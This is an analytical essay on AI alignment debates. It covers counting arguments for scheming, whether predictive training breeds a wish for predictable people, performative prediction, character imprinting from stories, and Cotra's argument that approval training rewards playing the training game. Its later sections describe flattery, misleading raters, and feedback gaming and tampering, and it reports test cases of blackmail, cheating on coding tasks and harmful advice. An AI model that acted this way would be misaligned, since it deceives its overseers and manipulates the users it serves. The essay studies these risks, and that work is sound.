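- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, and the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle that has a quarter of the area.

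How likely goals about people seem also depends on what we count. People are one of an enormous number of kinds of object in the universe, but a large share of the sentences on the internet concern people and what they want. Neither count describes how training produces a goal, though sentences from the internet are at least used in training.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake. He said they had counted functions (complete assignments of answers) when they should have counted the ways to implement them, and that simple functions have many more implementations. If a network were a program of 100 bits and a rule for addition used 20 of them, the other 80 could be anything, so 2^80 programs would follow the rule. A table of memorised answers that used 70 bits would leave only 30 free, which gives 2^30 programs. Programs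 that follow the rule would outnumber those that use the table by 2^50 to 1, so on Hubinger's way of counting, we should expect networks to learn to add.

The same repair can bring back the worry about strange goals. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes present the counting argument for schemers as a simplicity argument, with Hubinger measuring simplicity by the length of the code. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "the goal is" followed by whatever junk happens to be in memory, and the shorter specification allows a goal about anything, including aardvarks or abacuses.

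Byrnes says his version of the counting argument depends on scheming. If a system is capable enough to perform well in training whatever its goal, then every goal scores well, and goals that have nothing to do with people vastly outnumber the rest. He agrees that counting provides negligible evidence if this kind of scheming is ruled out. A system that doesn't scheme needs a goal that itself leads it to answer people well, such as a wish for thanks rather than a wish for helium. So the chance that a goal concerns people depends heavily on the chance that the system is a schemer.

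Carlsmith defended a weaker form of the argument in his comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In his example, Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all you know, it's sensible to put a high probability on Chinese. Suppose you then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have led you to guess the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this mistake tells you much about where Bob ate. Seeing Bob seek out Mexican food in another city where it was hard to find would tell you more. Likewise, the fact that networks learn to add is evidence against scheming only if someone can name a property that training favours and schemers lack.

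I think Carlsmith is right that if all we know is that there are more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones, we should guess that Bob will go to a Chinese restaurant. But with goals about humans, we know more than the number of possible goals. We also know that the AI was trained on human text and human approval. It might still acquire goals that aren't about humans, but it would be odd to expect that just because there are more of them.

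Matthew Barnett, who is also sceptical of AI doom, agreed with Belrose and Pope that the counting argument is weak but objected to their conclusion that the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1%. He thought a better argument for scheming was that developers might accidentally reward it.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a similar middle position. Most possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, and many would produce little more than a blob of brain. Clever animals have legs anyway, because selection favours legs. The paper treats a count as some evidence, but gives it less weight the less it resembles the way developers train systems. The reader who made the cat-girl bet reached a similar view. Using numbers invented on the spot, the reader put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one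 in 10^9999, then raised it to about 20% for one built from a language model and perhaps 50% after further training. If that is roughly how the estimate goes, the original count has almost no effect on the final number.

### An invented calculation

The chance that a system ends up with a harmful goal about people is a product:

P(harmful goal about people) = P(lasting goal) × P(about people, given a lasting goal) × P(harmful, given a lasting goal about people)

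"Harmful" here means that people would suffer if the system could pursue the goal freely. The numbers below are invented, and nobody in the debate has endorsed them. The "alien drives" row is meant to resemble Yudkowsky and Soares's position, and the "human-like drives" row is meant to resemble Belrose and Pope's.

| Assumptions | Lasting goal | About people | Harmful | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
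| Alien drives | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 8.6% |
| Human-like drives | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.0% |
| Alien drives, but fewer lasting goals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 4.8% |
| Alien drives, but more goals about people | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 68% |
| Alien drives, but less harm | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45% |

The two camps' figures differ by only a factor of about four because their disagreements partly cancel. Replacing the pessimists' chance of a lasting goal with the optimists' roughly halves the pessimists' figure. Doing the same for the chance of harm divides it by 19, the largest disagreement. But doing it for the chance that the goal is about people multiplies the figure by eight, which moves it further from the optimists' answer. Someone who accepts Pope's point about human data and also thinks that near misses are disastrous gets 68%, the highest number in the table. Human data makes goals about people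 more likely, which is reassuring only if there is some further reason to expect those goals to be benign.

The low figure for alien drives isn't reassuring either, because that row leaves an 81% chance of a lasting goal that has nothing to do with people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful system with such a goal to kill everyone as a side effect. The figure also depends on which goals count as being about people. If the tangled drives they describe count, 0.1 could easily become 0.5, which would raise the product to 43%.

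The middle number can take scheming into account. Carlsmith's estimate of a 25% chance of scheming, given above, already assumes a system with coherent goals. If 5% of schemers and 60% of other systems have a goal about people, the chance that a system has such a goal is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60, or about 46%. The 5% and 60% are guesses, and a reader who thinks most training now concerns mathematics and code might lower the 60% substantially.

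Belrose and Pope object more radically to the idea that a network might acquire a lasting goal. They think goals are only a way to describe patterns of behaviour, and that a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. One could say that the planner's inner objective is to avoid lawsuits. But if it searched through ever more plans, they expect it would pick ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital.

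Grace makes a milder version of this point. A house-tidying robot could run on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and reliably tidy the house without ever looking for new ways to do it. She thinks businesses might well prefer systems like that if more single-minded ones do too much damage.

Carlsmith answers that some goals do explain behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both that goal and how the ticket serves it. If an AI makes plans the way people do, calling its goals mere patterns doesn't make them less real. Barnett adds that people will deliberately build systems with goals. I find these replies convincing for AI agents that carry out long projects, but less so for a chatbot that flatters whoever is typing. An agent could also pursue every project it receives without having a lasting goal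 of its own.

### How human-like a safe motive has to be

The most important number in the table is the chance of harm, which depends on how closely an AI's motives would have to match ours. Yudkowsky and Soares think that caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. Grace replies that people's values differ too, so a future controlled by an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than one controlled by some other person. She also can't think of a concrete goal that is close enough to human values for training to produce it but would still be disastrous. I think "make people approve of you" is a fairly good candidate, although it's closer to one human motive than to human values as a whole.

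In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts the pessimists' claim that if a system has long-term goals that aren't exactly right, and pursues them with extreme power, the result is roughly worthless to people. He also expects current methods to produce motives too strange to be exactly right. He thinks early exposure to concepts such as honesty makes those concepts more likely to shape an AI's motives, but knowing what a concept means doesn't make a system care about it.

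Carlsmith disagrees about which motives have to be right. He thinks developers need a system that follows instructions and turns down chances to deceive people or take power, but not one they would trust to run the universe. A person can refuse to steal without sharing the shopkeeper's hopes for the future. On his view, an AI's refusal could even rest on odd concepts, as long as it held up in the dangerous situations the AI actually met. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes on specially designed pictures that no person would make.

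A wish for approval might be fairly harmless in a system that also firmly refuses to manipulate people or seize the feedback records, but it would be much more dangerous on its own. The probability of harm depends on what else a system wants and what it refuses to do, which is a reason not to give a single probability for all approval-seeking systems.

Carlsmith admits that a system with some long-term goal might look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't quite cover. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what the system will refuse in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this kind of refusal in AIs that are smarter than people, and wants developers who have to rely on it to stop as soon as they can.

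### Whether anyone could test these predictions

Barnett returned to the debate in November 2025 with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written with Erdil and Besiroglu, two co-founders of the AI company Mechanize. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about future superintelligence makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because many different goals could lead it to act friendly. Barnett and his co-authors reply that one could say the same about anyone. For example, a coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

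Yudkowsky and Soares discount a model's friendliness because developers trained it repeatedly until it talked that way. The cookie example leaves this out, since the coworker didn't get the job through thousands of rounds of selection for seeming generous. Still, their reason only explains why friendliness is weak evidence of good motives, and doesn't make friendliness evidence of bad ones.

On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour that they think support their theory, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT's sycophancy and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are recognisably human, and that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

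*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply by S.K., disputes this. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it online, which S.K. considers an alien drive. Grok played Hitler after an instruction that only told it not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims, and hardly any person would respond that way. S.K. also points out that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so we learn little from the absence of plots to do so.

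Calling a drive human or alien tells us little about whether it is dangerous. If Barnett and colleagues are right, goals about people become more likely, but their example shows that a human motive can be monstrous. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the alien question a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

Yudkowsky has responded to the criticism that his forecast can't be tested. He says an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. That is sometimes true. For example, we can say more about the climate in 2100 than about the weather in two months. But climate scientists can check their models against a century of measurements, and nobody has a comparable record for the goals of superintelligent machines. The lack of a record also counts against a confident forecast that such machines will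 be safe.

Carlsmith argues, more fairly, that if people count a model's strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, they should count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it's easier. Researchers can already apply this standard to goals about people, using tests in which gaining approval conflicts with a model's habits. These tests can't yet show what a model with a lasting goal would do if nobody could stop it, which is where the camps' estimates differ most.

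## Whether predicting human text creates a wish for predictable humans

In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky guessed that a system trained really hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that fit its definition of a human, never appeared in its training data and are much easier to predict than people. He called this a "very primitive, very basic, very unreliable wild guess". These pseudo-people correspond to the ice cream in his ice cream example.

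Quintin Pope replied that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. He thinks GPT models predict text without wanting to. He compares them to water, which loses gravitational energy by running downhill but never digs out a lake bed to sink further. He also points out that human brains get an enormous amount of practice at predicting what the eyes will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make those predictions more accurate.

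Pope's most direct evidence is that when a prompt tells a model it has some influence over its future training data, the model chooses texts that suit the character the prompt describes, not simply the texts that are easiest to predict. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's guess, because Pope gave no figures and a model might prefer easy text without being able to tell which text is easy for it. A better test would measure the model's loss on each text in advance, then check whether it tends to choose low-loss text whichever character it plays.

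Pope later conceded that he had overstated his claim about people. The brain uses some of its own activity as input to its reward signals, and some of that activity may track how predictable the surroundings are. People also keep learning from reward, and the brain sometimes credits the wrong cause. If bad things tend to follow confusing scenes, a person might come to dislike the confusion itself. Pope still thinks few people care much about predicting well for its own sake.

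A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's guess was about liking things that are easy to predict, which differs from valuing correct predictions. A person who valued correct predictions might study a difficult neighbour for years, while a person who liked predictable people would move next door to a more predictable one. People's avoidance of dark rooms is weak evidence about whether they like predictable people. Another commenter remembered sitting in a noisy history class and wishing that fewer conversations were going on, and suggested that people want a mix, because too little surprise bores them and too much overwhelms them. So people do have something that resembles the taste Yudkowsky had in mind, but practice at prediction may not have produced it. Whether such practice would produce it in a language model depends on what the training can strengthen.

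### What a fixed corpus can reward

Suppose half of a corpus consists of form letters and half of arguments between friends. Even a perfect predictor pays 1 bit per token on the form letters and 4 bits per token on the arguments, because that much real uncertainty remains. (A bit is the loss on a fair coin flip, and the formula is the earlier one with logarithms to base 2.) The lowest possible average is

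0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 bits per token

If form letters made up nine-tenths of the text, the same predictor would average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 bits. More predictable writers would nearly halve the loss. Once the network predicts both kinds of text as well as possible, more skill could not lower the loss further.

A network trained on a fixed corpus can't lower its training loss by making people more predictable, because the text is already written. Training even penalises a tilt towards predictable people if the tilt shows up in the network's predictions. Suppose half the documents are form letters, which are easy to predict, and half are arguments, which are harder. If the network gives each kind a 50% probability at the start of a document, predicting the kind adds 1 bit to its loss. If it gives form letters 90%, that rises to 1.74 bits on average.

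Now let the text depend on the network's weights. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive the gradient for such cases. Write D for the probability of each text arising, given how the system behaves. Then

gradient of average loss = E[∇ loss] + E[loss × ∇ log D]

where E is the average over the texts that arise. The part with ∇ loss, call it the prediction term, improves the predictions for whatever text turns up. The part with ∇ log D, the data term, changes which text turns up, and makes low-loss text more common.

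To put numbers on this, suppose a single weight, w, affects only how hard the system nudges its users towards writing form letters. The share of form letters is σ(w), the same S-shaped function as before, and it starts at 0.5. The weight has no effect on how well the network predicts any given text, so the prediction term is zero. Raising w slightly changes log D by +0.5 per unit for form letters and −0.5 for arguments, so the data term is

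0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 × (−0.5) = −0.75

Training moves weights against the gradient, so using the full gradient would increase w and make form letters more common. Ordinary training leaves out the data term, so it doesn't change w. In a real network the same weights both predict text and shape behaviour, so training on a fixed corpus could still change how the system treats people, but it wouldn't systematically push the system to make them duller rather than livelier.

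This is a strong argument against Yudkowsky's guess for pretraining, but not a proof, since a network might acquire a preference for predictable people while learning something else, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. But that agent took actions, and training strengthened whatever produced the successful ones. A network that only predicts a fixed corpus can't make the people in it easier to predict, so training never reinforces doing so.

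### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely. Other performative predictions make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to take another road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model and its release then changes the data.

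Perdomo and colleagues distinguish retraining on shifted data from choosing the best possible forecast. They use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A model trained on old data forecasts 70%. People see the forecast, and the true chance becomes 74%. Developers retrain the model to forecast 74%, the true chance becomes 74.8%, and after a few more rounds the forecast and the true chance both settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call the model *performatively stable* at this point, because retraining it on the data it produces wouldn't change it.

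The forecast with the lowest squared error is 83.3%, although the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time.

| Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (where retraining stops) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (best score) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

An exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes the coin more regular, which raises the score more than the forecast's error lowers it. This gain comes from the data term. Retraining never leads to the exaggerated forecast, because each round treats the latest data as fixed and uses only the prediction term.

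Retraining did make the coin a little more predictable, moving it from 70% heads to 75%, although nothing in the procedure selected for predictability. Retraining can also make outcomes less predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which it settles on the setting with the highest loss. Izzo and colleagues give one in which full retraining alternates between two extremes forever. To restore the data term, they had to design a special algorithm that estimates how the weights affect the data by comparing how the data changed over successive releases.

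The same reasoning applies when a chatbot's users pick up its phrases and post them online, and developers train the next model on those posts. Web text may then be easier for the next model to predict, but the earlier model gained nothing from this, and the next model learns from the text as it already is. Language might well become more uniform this way even if no system wants it to.

A forecaster that tried to maximise its score would be more troublesome. Language models are trained on log loss, which is a *proper scoring rule*, so honest probabilities earn the best expected score as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world when forecasts do affect the outcome, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with two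 outcomes and audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) finds that the score-maximising report generally doesn't match what the expert believes. It shows how to design rules that make the report arbitrarily close to accurate when there are two outcomes and the expert has limited influence, but proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so we shouldn't expect a better scoring rule to make a score-maximising model honest.

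In 2019 Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, wrote a story about a machine, the Predict-O-Matic, that raises the question of when a predictor would seek out self-fulfilling forecasts. In the discussion afterwards, he described a person who keeps asking the machine what they will do next, and who often does what it predicts if they can see how to. The machine learns which predictions work best as suggestions, and the person's behaviour becomes increasingly regular. Neither is trying to make this happen, but Demski thought the two together amounted to a kind of optimisation.

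One critic replied that the machine wouldn't search for self-fulfilling forecasts by default, because it can't use its prediction as an input before computing it, and nothing identifies the computer on the desk as the one making the prediction. Another participant doubted that this would last. A network that has to model itself stores information about its own predictions twice, and since training favours simpler networks, the network might merge the two copies and so come to represent itself as the predictor. A third thought that if a network's predictions affect the data used to score it, training would favour networks that find self-fulfilling forecasts, because such forecasts come true. This participant agreed, however, that a network trained on data it can't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way.

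The coin fits that last view, since retraining ended at a forecast that came true. But there can be several forecasts that would each come true if made, such as one of a bank run and one of a quiet week. Under ordinary retraining, the machine's starting forecasts and people's reactions determine which one it settles on, with no extra pressure towards the more predictable outcome. That pressure requires a process that compares whole histories and keeps the ones with lower loss.

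### Selection between training runs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a learning algorithm acts on an incentive to change the people whose behavior it predicts. Their example is a news site that scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can do better by learning what readers like or by changing the readers, such as by driving away those who are hard to predict. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learning algorithm behaves as though it didn't, and *revealed* if the algorithm would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

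In their simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, such a guess adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it by 1 a step later. A learner trained with ordinary gradient descent kept guessing zero anyway.

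The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often started making the bad guess, even though the loss had not changed. A learner whose guesses happened to drift above 0.5 got an easier environment, scored better and was copied. The effect was stronger when copying was more frequent.

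A second experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent's algorithm to count only the present reward, which should lead it to defect. The basic algorithm did defect without the outer layer of selection, but with selection, agents often learned to cooperate. More surprisingly, Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five with no outer selection. Its current move usually resembled its previous one, so cooperating tended to coincide with the good situations that earlier cooperation had created. The algorithm mistakenly credited the current move for those situations, which is the kind of error Pope described in people.

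The last experiment simulated the news site. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the site less. Over 20 trials, recommenders under population-based training became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, those under population-based training changed readers less, so it seems a system has to be fairly good at prediction before it benefits from this incentive.

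The recommender that ended up with an audience of one type is about as close as an experiment has come to a system that makes people predictable. But this was a toy experiment, with a very small network and simulated readers whom the researchers had built to be changeable. Selection kept whatever weights had produced an audience that was easier to predict, and there is no reason to think the recommender represented predictable readers as an outcome and aimed for it.

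Krueger and colleagues also tried to fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its manipulation. This brought the bad behaviour close to normal levels in the two small experiments, with some exceptions, but didn't work well on the news site.

Developers of assistants also compare versions and keep the best one. Changing people gives a version no advantage when the comparison uses fixed text. But if developers compare how users behave after weeks with each version, one that has made its users more predictable could come out ahead, provided the measure rewards predictability. This selection pressure is weak when there are few versions. Picking the best of eight provides at most three bits of selection, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions of weights repeatedly.

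Reinforcement learning on conversations can bring back the data term in a stronger form. The term multiplies a loss by the gradient of a log probability, and the reinforcement step for assistants multiplies a score by the same kind of gradient. If developers train on whole conversations and reward a system for guessing the user's next message, the system could earn more reward by making the user repetitive.

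Assistants usually earn reward for finished tasks and satisfied users, so users' predictability matters only where it goes along with those, which might be quite often. Users who change their minds halfway through probably lower an assistant's reward, and training could strengthen a habit of steering users towards simple requests, or even a dislike of changeable people. This seems a more likely route than pretraining to something like Yudkowsky's guess, but the preference would come from reward, and practice at prediction would only help the assistant recognize which users will be difficult.

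### Wishes learned from characters

Predicting human text might also give a system goals without making it want to predict well. People in text want things, and predicting the text requires working out what those things are. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style, and points out that inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict.

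Inferring a writer's character reduces prediction loss. Suppose a writer is equally likely to be effusive or curt, and at some point in a letter effusive writers put "thanks" 80% of the time and curt ones 10%. A predictor that can't tell them apart gives "thanks" a probability of 45%, and its average loss on whether the word appears is 0.99 bits. Working out the writer's character reduces that to 0.60 bits. So even training on a fixed corpus, with no data term, strengthens the parts of the model that represent what people are like and what they want.

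On this account, later training builds the assistant's character out of that machinery, and the wishes come with that character. Marks and colleagues, who set out the persona selection model, give an example. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in the later training rewarded this particular goal. Making paperclips is the misaligned AI's goal in a well-known thought experiment, and the model apparently filled in a secret that would suit an AI character. However, the sentence it was completing already presupposed a secret goal, and naming a goal doesn't show that the model would pursue it.

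*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides better evidence, because its experiments changed the stories and measured the effect on the assistant. The researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with a spreadsheet or through a hard time. They could keep the dialogue the same and change only the narration. In one version, the helper's body language suggested that they liked spreadsheet work and disliked giving emotional support. In another, it suggested the reverse. The helper never mentioned a preference and gave good help either way.

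After training, the assistant had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task.

| Training stories | Chose the spreadsheet task | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The right-hand column covers tasks that never appeared in the stories, so the preference spread somewhat beyond spreadsheets. The model learned to produce stories token by token and was never rewarded for choosing anything, yet its own choices showed a preference that was only implicit in the stories.

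The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful person who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who turned rude, and in none with users who stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate for rude users was 0.9%. So a character can influence the assistant even when it is rare in the training data.

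How much the assistant takes after a character depends on how closely the character resembles it. It adopted the distinctive quirk of helpful characters about 50% of the time and that of dismissive characters about 10% of the time. Instructing the assistant to be dismissive reversed this preference. Oddly, it also took after characters who owned mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities more than otherwise identical characters who owned mugs from less prestigious universities (49.6% versus 21.7%).

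This suggests a more ordinary source for a wish for predictable humans than the one Yudkowsky proposes. The characters most like an assistant are people in helping jobs, such as receptionists, tutors and support staff. When they write about their work, they often complain about clients who are vague or moody or who keep changing their minds. An assistant could plausibly pick up a mild preference for easy people from them, much as Kimi picked up a distaste for spreadsheets, though no experiment in *Story Imprinting* tests this. The preference would also have human limits, since a receptionist who longs for simpler clients rarely wants to replace them with lifeless substitutes.

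The character account has several weak points. According to its abstract, *Story Imprinting* may conflict with the persona selection model, because its stories were about people and contained no AIs. If training only refines the model's picture of the Assistant, it isn't clear why stories about people would change it. The experiments also used stories built around one trait, whereas pretraining text contains a huge number of characters with conflicting preferences. Finally, a model can state a preference between two tasks without having a goal that guides its plans in new situations.

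The Assistant may also have a special status among the characters a model plays. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) examined how models playing various characters recognise text as their own, and found that all of the characters used the Assistant as a reference point. None of the 22 other characters tried in its place worked the same way. *Many Are My Names* (2026) looked inside the networks and found that characters a model role-plays keep a core of the Assistant's features, while characters in stories it writes keep much less. The Assistant's goals could therefore carry over into many of the roles the model plays, which would make them matter more than the goals of a villain in a story.

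Even so, a model can slip out of character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a direction in Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity to measure how Assistant-like the model was, and found that it became less so while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress. A wish that belongs to a character might therefore weaken or vanish mid-conversation, so it is unlikely to be a lasting goal unless further training makes it stable.

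All of this concerns what the characters want, but Yudkowsky was guessing about the system that produces them. Marks and colleagues describe that system in two ways: as an alien creature that acts out the Assistant for its own reasons, or as something like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no preference about how it goes. They are unsure how fully the characters explain what AI assistants do. Pope's observation that models choose training text to suit the character fits the operating system better. A model that kept steering its users towards duller and more repetitive messages, whatever character it was playing, would fit the alien and be the first real evidence for Yudkowsky's wild guess.

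## Whether maximising approval creates a wish for approval

Training on approval differs from training on a fixed text because a chatbot's reply can change the person who rates it. A compliment, a comforting lie or a push towards some decision can raise the rating. Training on approval therefore rewards a system for influencing people, whether or not the influence is good for them. It is less clear whether such a system would come to want approval or only pick up habits that tend to earn it.

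Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gives one of the best-known arguments for expecting training to produce more than habits. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a huge range of tasks, using human ratings along with other scores. Alex knows that it is a model in training, and it understands its raters at least as well as a law firm associate understands what affects their chance of making partner, including how much they drink at happy hour. Cotra argues that training would push Alex towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the raters and ignoring what they intended whenever doing so earned a higher rating.

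### Twenty wrong ratings in a thousand

Suppose raters judge a system's answers to 1,000 questions, and the system can give each question either a good answer or a merely pleasing one. For 980 of the questions, the raters can tell which answer is good and approve only of that one. For the other 20, they have the facts wrong or have a bias they don't notice, and they approve only of the pleasing answer.

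| What the system aims at | Approvals where raters are right | Approvals where raters are wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Approval, and it spots every mistake | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

Both systems give the same answers to the 980 correctly rated questions, so those ratings favour neither. The 20 mistaken ratings all favour the system that aims at approval. If the company corrects 18 of them, that system still leads by two, and if it corrects all 20, the systems tie. This is why Cotra says that straightforward honesty can at best match playing the training game.

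A smaller lead still matters less. As a rough model, suppose training works like breeding, so that each round every motive's share grows in proportion to its average score. With 20 mistakes per thousand, an approval motive that starts at 1% would need about 230 rounds to reach half the population. With two per thousand, it would need about 2,300 rounds, and training might well end before then.

The table also assumes that the system recognises every mistake. Suppose instead that it spots 16 of the 20 but wrongly suspects a mistake in 1% of the 980 correct cases, or about ten. It gains 16 approvals and loses ten, so it leads the honest system by only six. If it wrongly suspects 2% of them, it loses about 20 and falls behind. At that error rate, a suspected mistake is real only 45% of the time, so a system that accounted for this would give the good answer anyway. As raters improve, real mistakes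 become rarer and a larger share of the suspected ones are false alarms.

Studying the raters may also take attention away from the task. If that spoils three answers in a thousand, the lead of 20 shrinks to 17, but a lead of two becomes a deficit of one. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra accepts that honesty might win because it is simpler, if it earned almost as much reward. She doesn't expect it to earn that much, because she thinks people have large blind spots.

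Her examples make this plausible. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for hiding or softening any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun, and today's engineers presumably hold some false beliefs just as firmly. People also tend to overvalue quick fixes and neglect rare disasters, so a system running a supply chain could please its raters by making daily operations more efficient while leaving the company more exposed to a rare shortage.

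The argument is less informative about what the system would learn from these mistakes. If all 20 come from raters who overrate confident answers, a habit of sounding confident is enough to get the whole gain. The system needs a model of what the raters will like only if the mistakes have little else in common, or if new ones keep appearing. So varied mistakes are more likely than frequent ones to turn a habit of pleasing people into an aim.

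### Better raters and earlier motives

Cotra argues that even if better raters were hired, Alex could still exploit their mistakes. She considers a version in which third-graders talk to Alex while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then sixth-graders talk to it while ninth-graders judge, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always watching. But she thinks Alex would know the sequence has to end, and could work out who the best available judges are and behave as if they were rating everything.

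Another remedy is to use raters with very different views, so that their biases cancel out. But Cotra thinks Alex could often guess what kind of person was rating it, and that flattery works on nearly everyone. Asking Alex to justify its answers would help in mathematics, where people can check a proof, but much less in economics or policy, where a persuasive argument can easily be wrong. Punishing misbehaviour after the fact might teach Alex to avoid only the misbehaviour that people could later discover.

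These replies are convincing about a system that already aims at reward, since each remedy changes what the system has to do to get reward without changing its aim. They are less convincing about how a system would acquire that aim. A system that started out wanting to help would also give honest answers to well-informed raters, and their approval would strengthen whatever made it answer honestly.

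Cotra considers whether a good motive could come first. Adults teach children not to steal at an age when children are bad at getting away with it, and most of those children grow into adults who don't steal even when they could. Alex might similarly learn early on that tricks are wrong. She doubts it, because many other attitudes would also have earned reward early in training, and because an aversion to tricks would have to survive constant rewards for dropping it. She adds that Alex isn't much like a child, since it has read a great deal about reward before receiving any.

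A pretrained model has also read about honest people, and if Marks and colleagues are right about personas, feedback training starts from a helpful character. The 20 mistakes would then put pressure on a motive that already does well on the other 980 questions. They might replace that motive with a wish for approval, or they might leave a helpful assistant that has learned to avoid a few unwelcome truths. Cotra allows for both, saying the pressure would be against having the good goal "or at least" against acting on it.

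She describes a kind of experiment that would reassure her. Researchers would show that a model can recognise red objects, reward it for approaching them, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead because training produces that behaviour more naturally. If they could make many such predictions, she would take more seriously the claim that training favours honesty even when honesty receives less reward. In 2022 she thought models did not understand their own situation well enough for a direct test of her argument. She compared testing them to aliens experimenting on mice to find out whether the humans heading for their planet would conquer it.

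### Four ways to be liked

The easiest way to please a rater depends on the task. When the system can do better work and the rater can recognise it, better work is the natural choice. For example, a student with a wrong proof will probably approve of a correct one. But the system can't make a hopeless business plan good, and an honest reply may disappoint the person who wrote the plan, however well the reply is written. In such cases, flattery can win approval that better work can't.

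A system can get better ratings by misleading people when they can't see something that matters, such as an error message from a booking system, but this is riskier than flattery if they check later. Changing the person is more ambitious. The system might talk someone into a decision that puts them in a good mood, or make them trust it more, and then get better ratings for the rest of the conversation. It could also try to change what they value. Williams and colleagues call exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement *feedback gaming*, and reserve *feedback tampering* for deeper and more lasting changes to the person.

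A system that wanted only approval would have no objection in principle to any of the four. It would choose among them by effort and risk. More skill wouldn't reliably make it more honest, because skill makes both good work and persuasion easier.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

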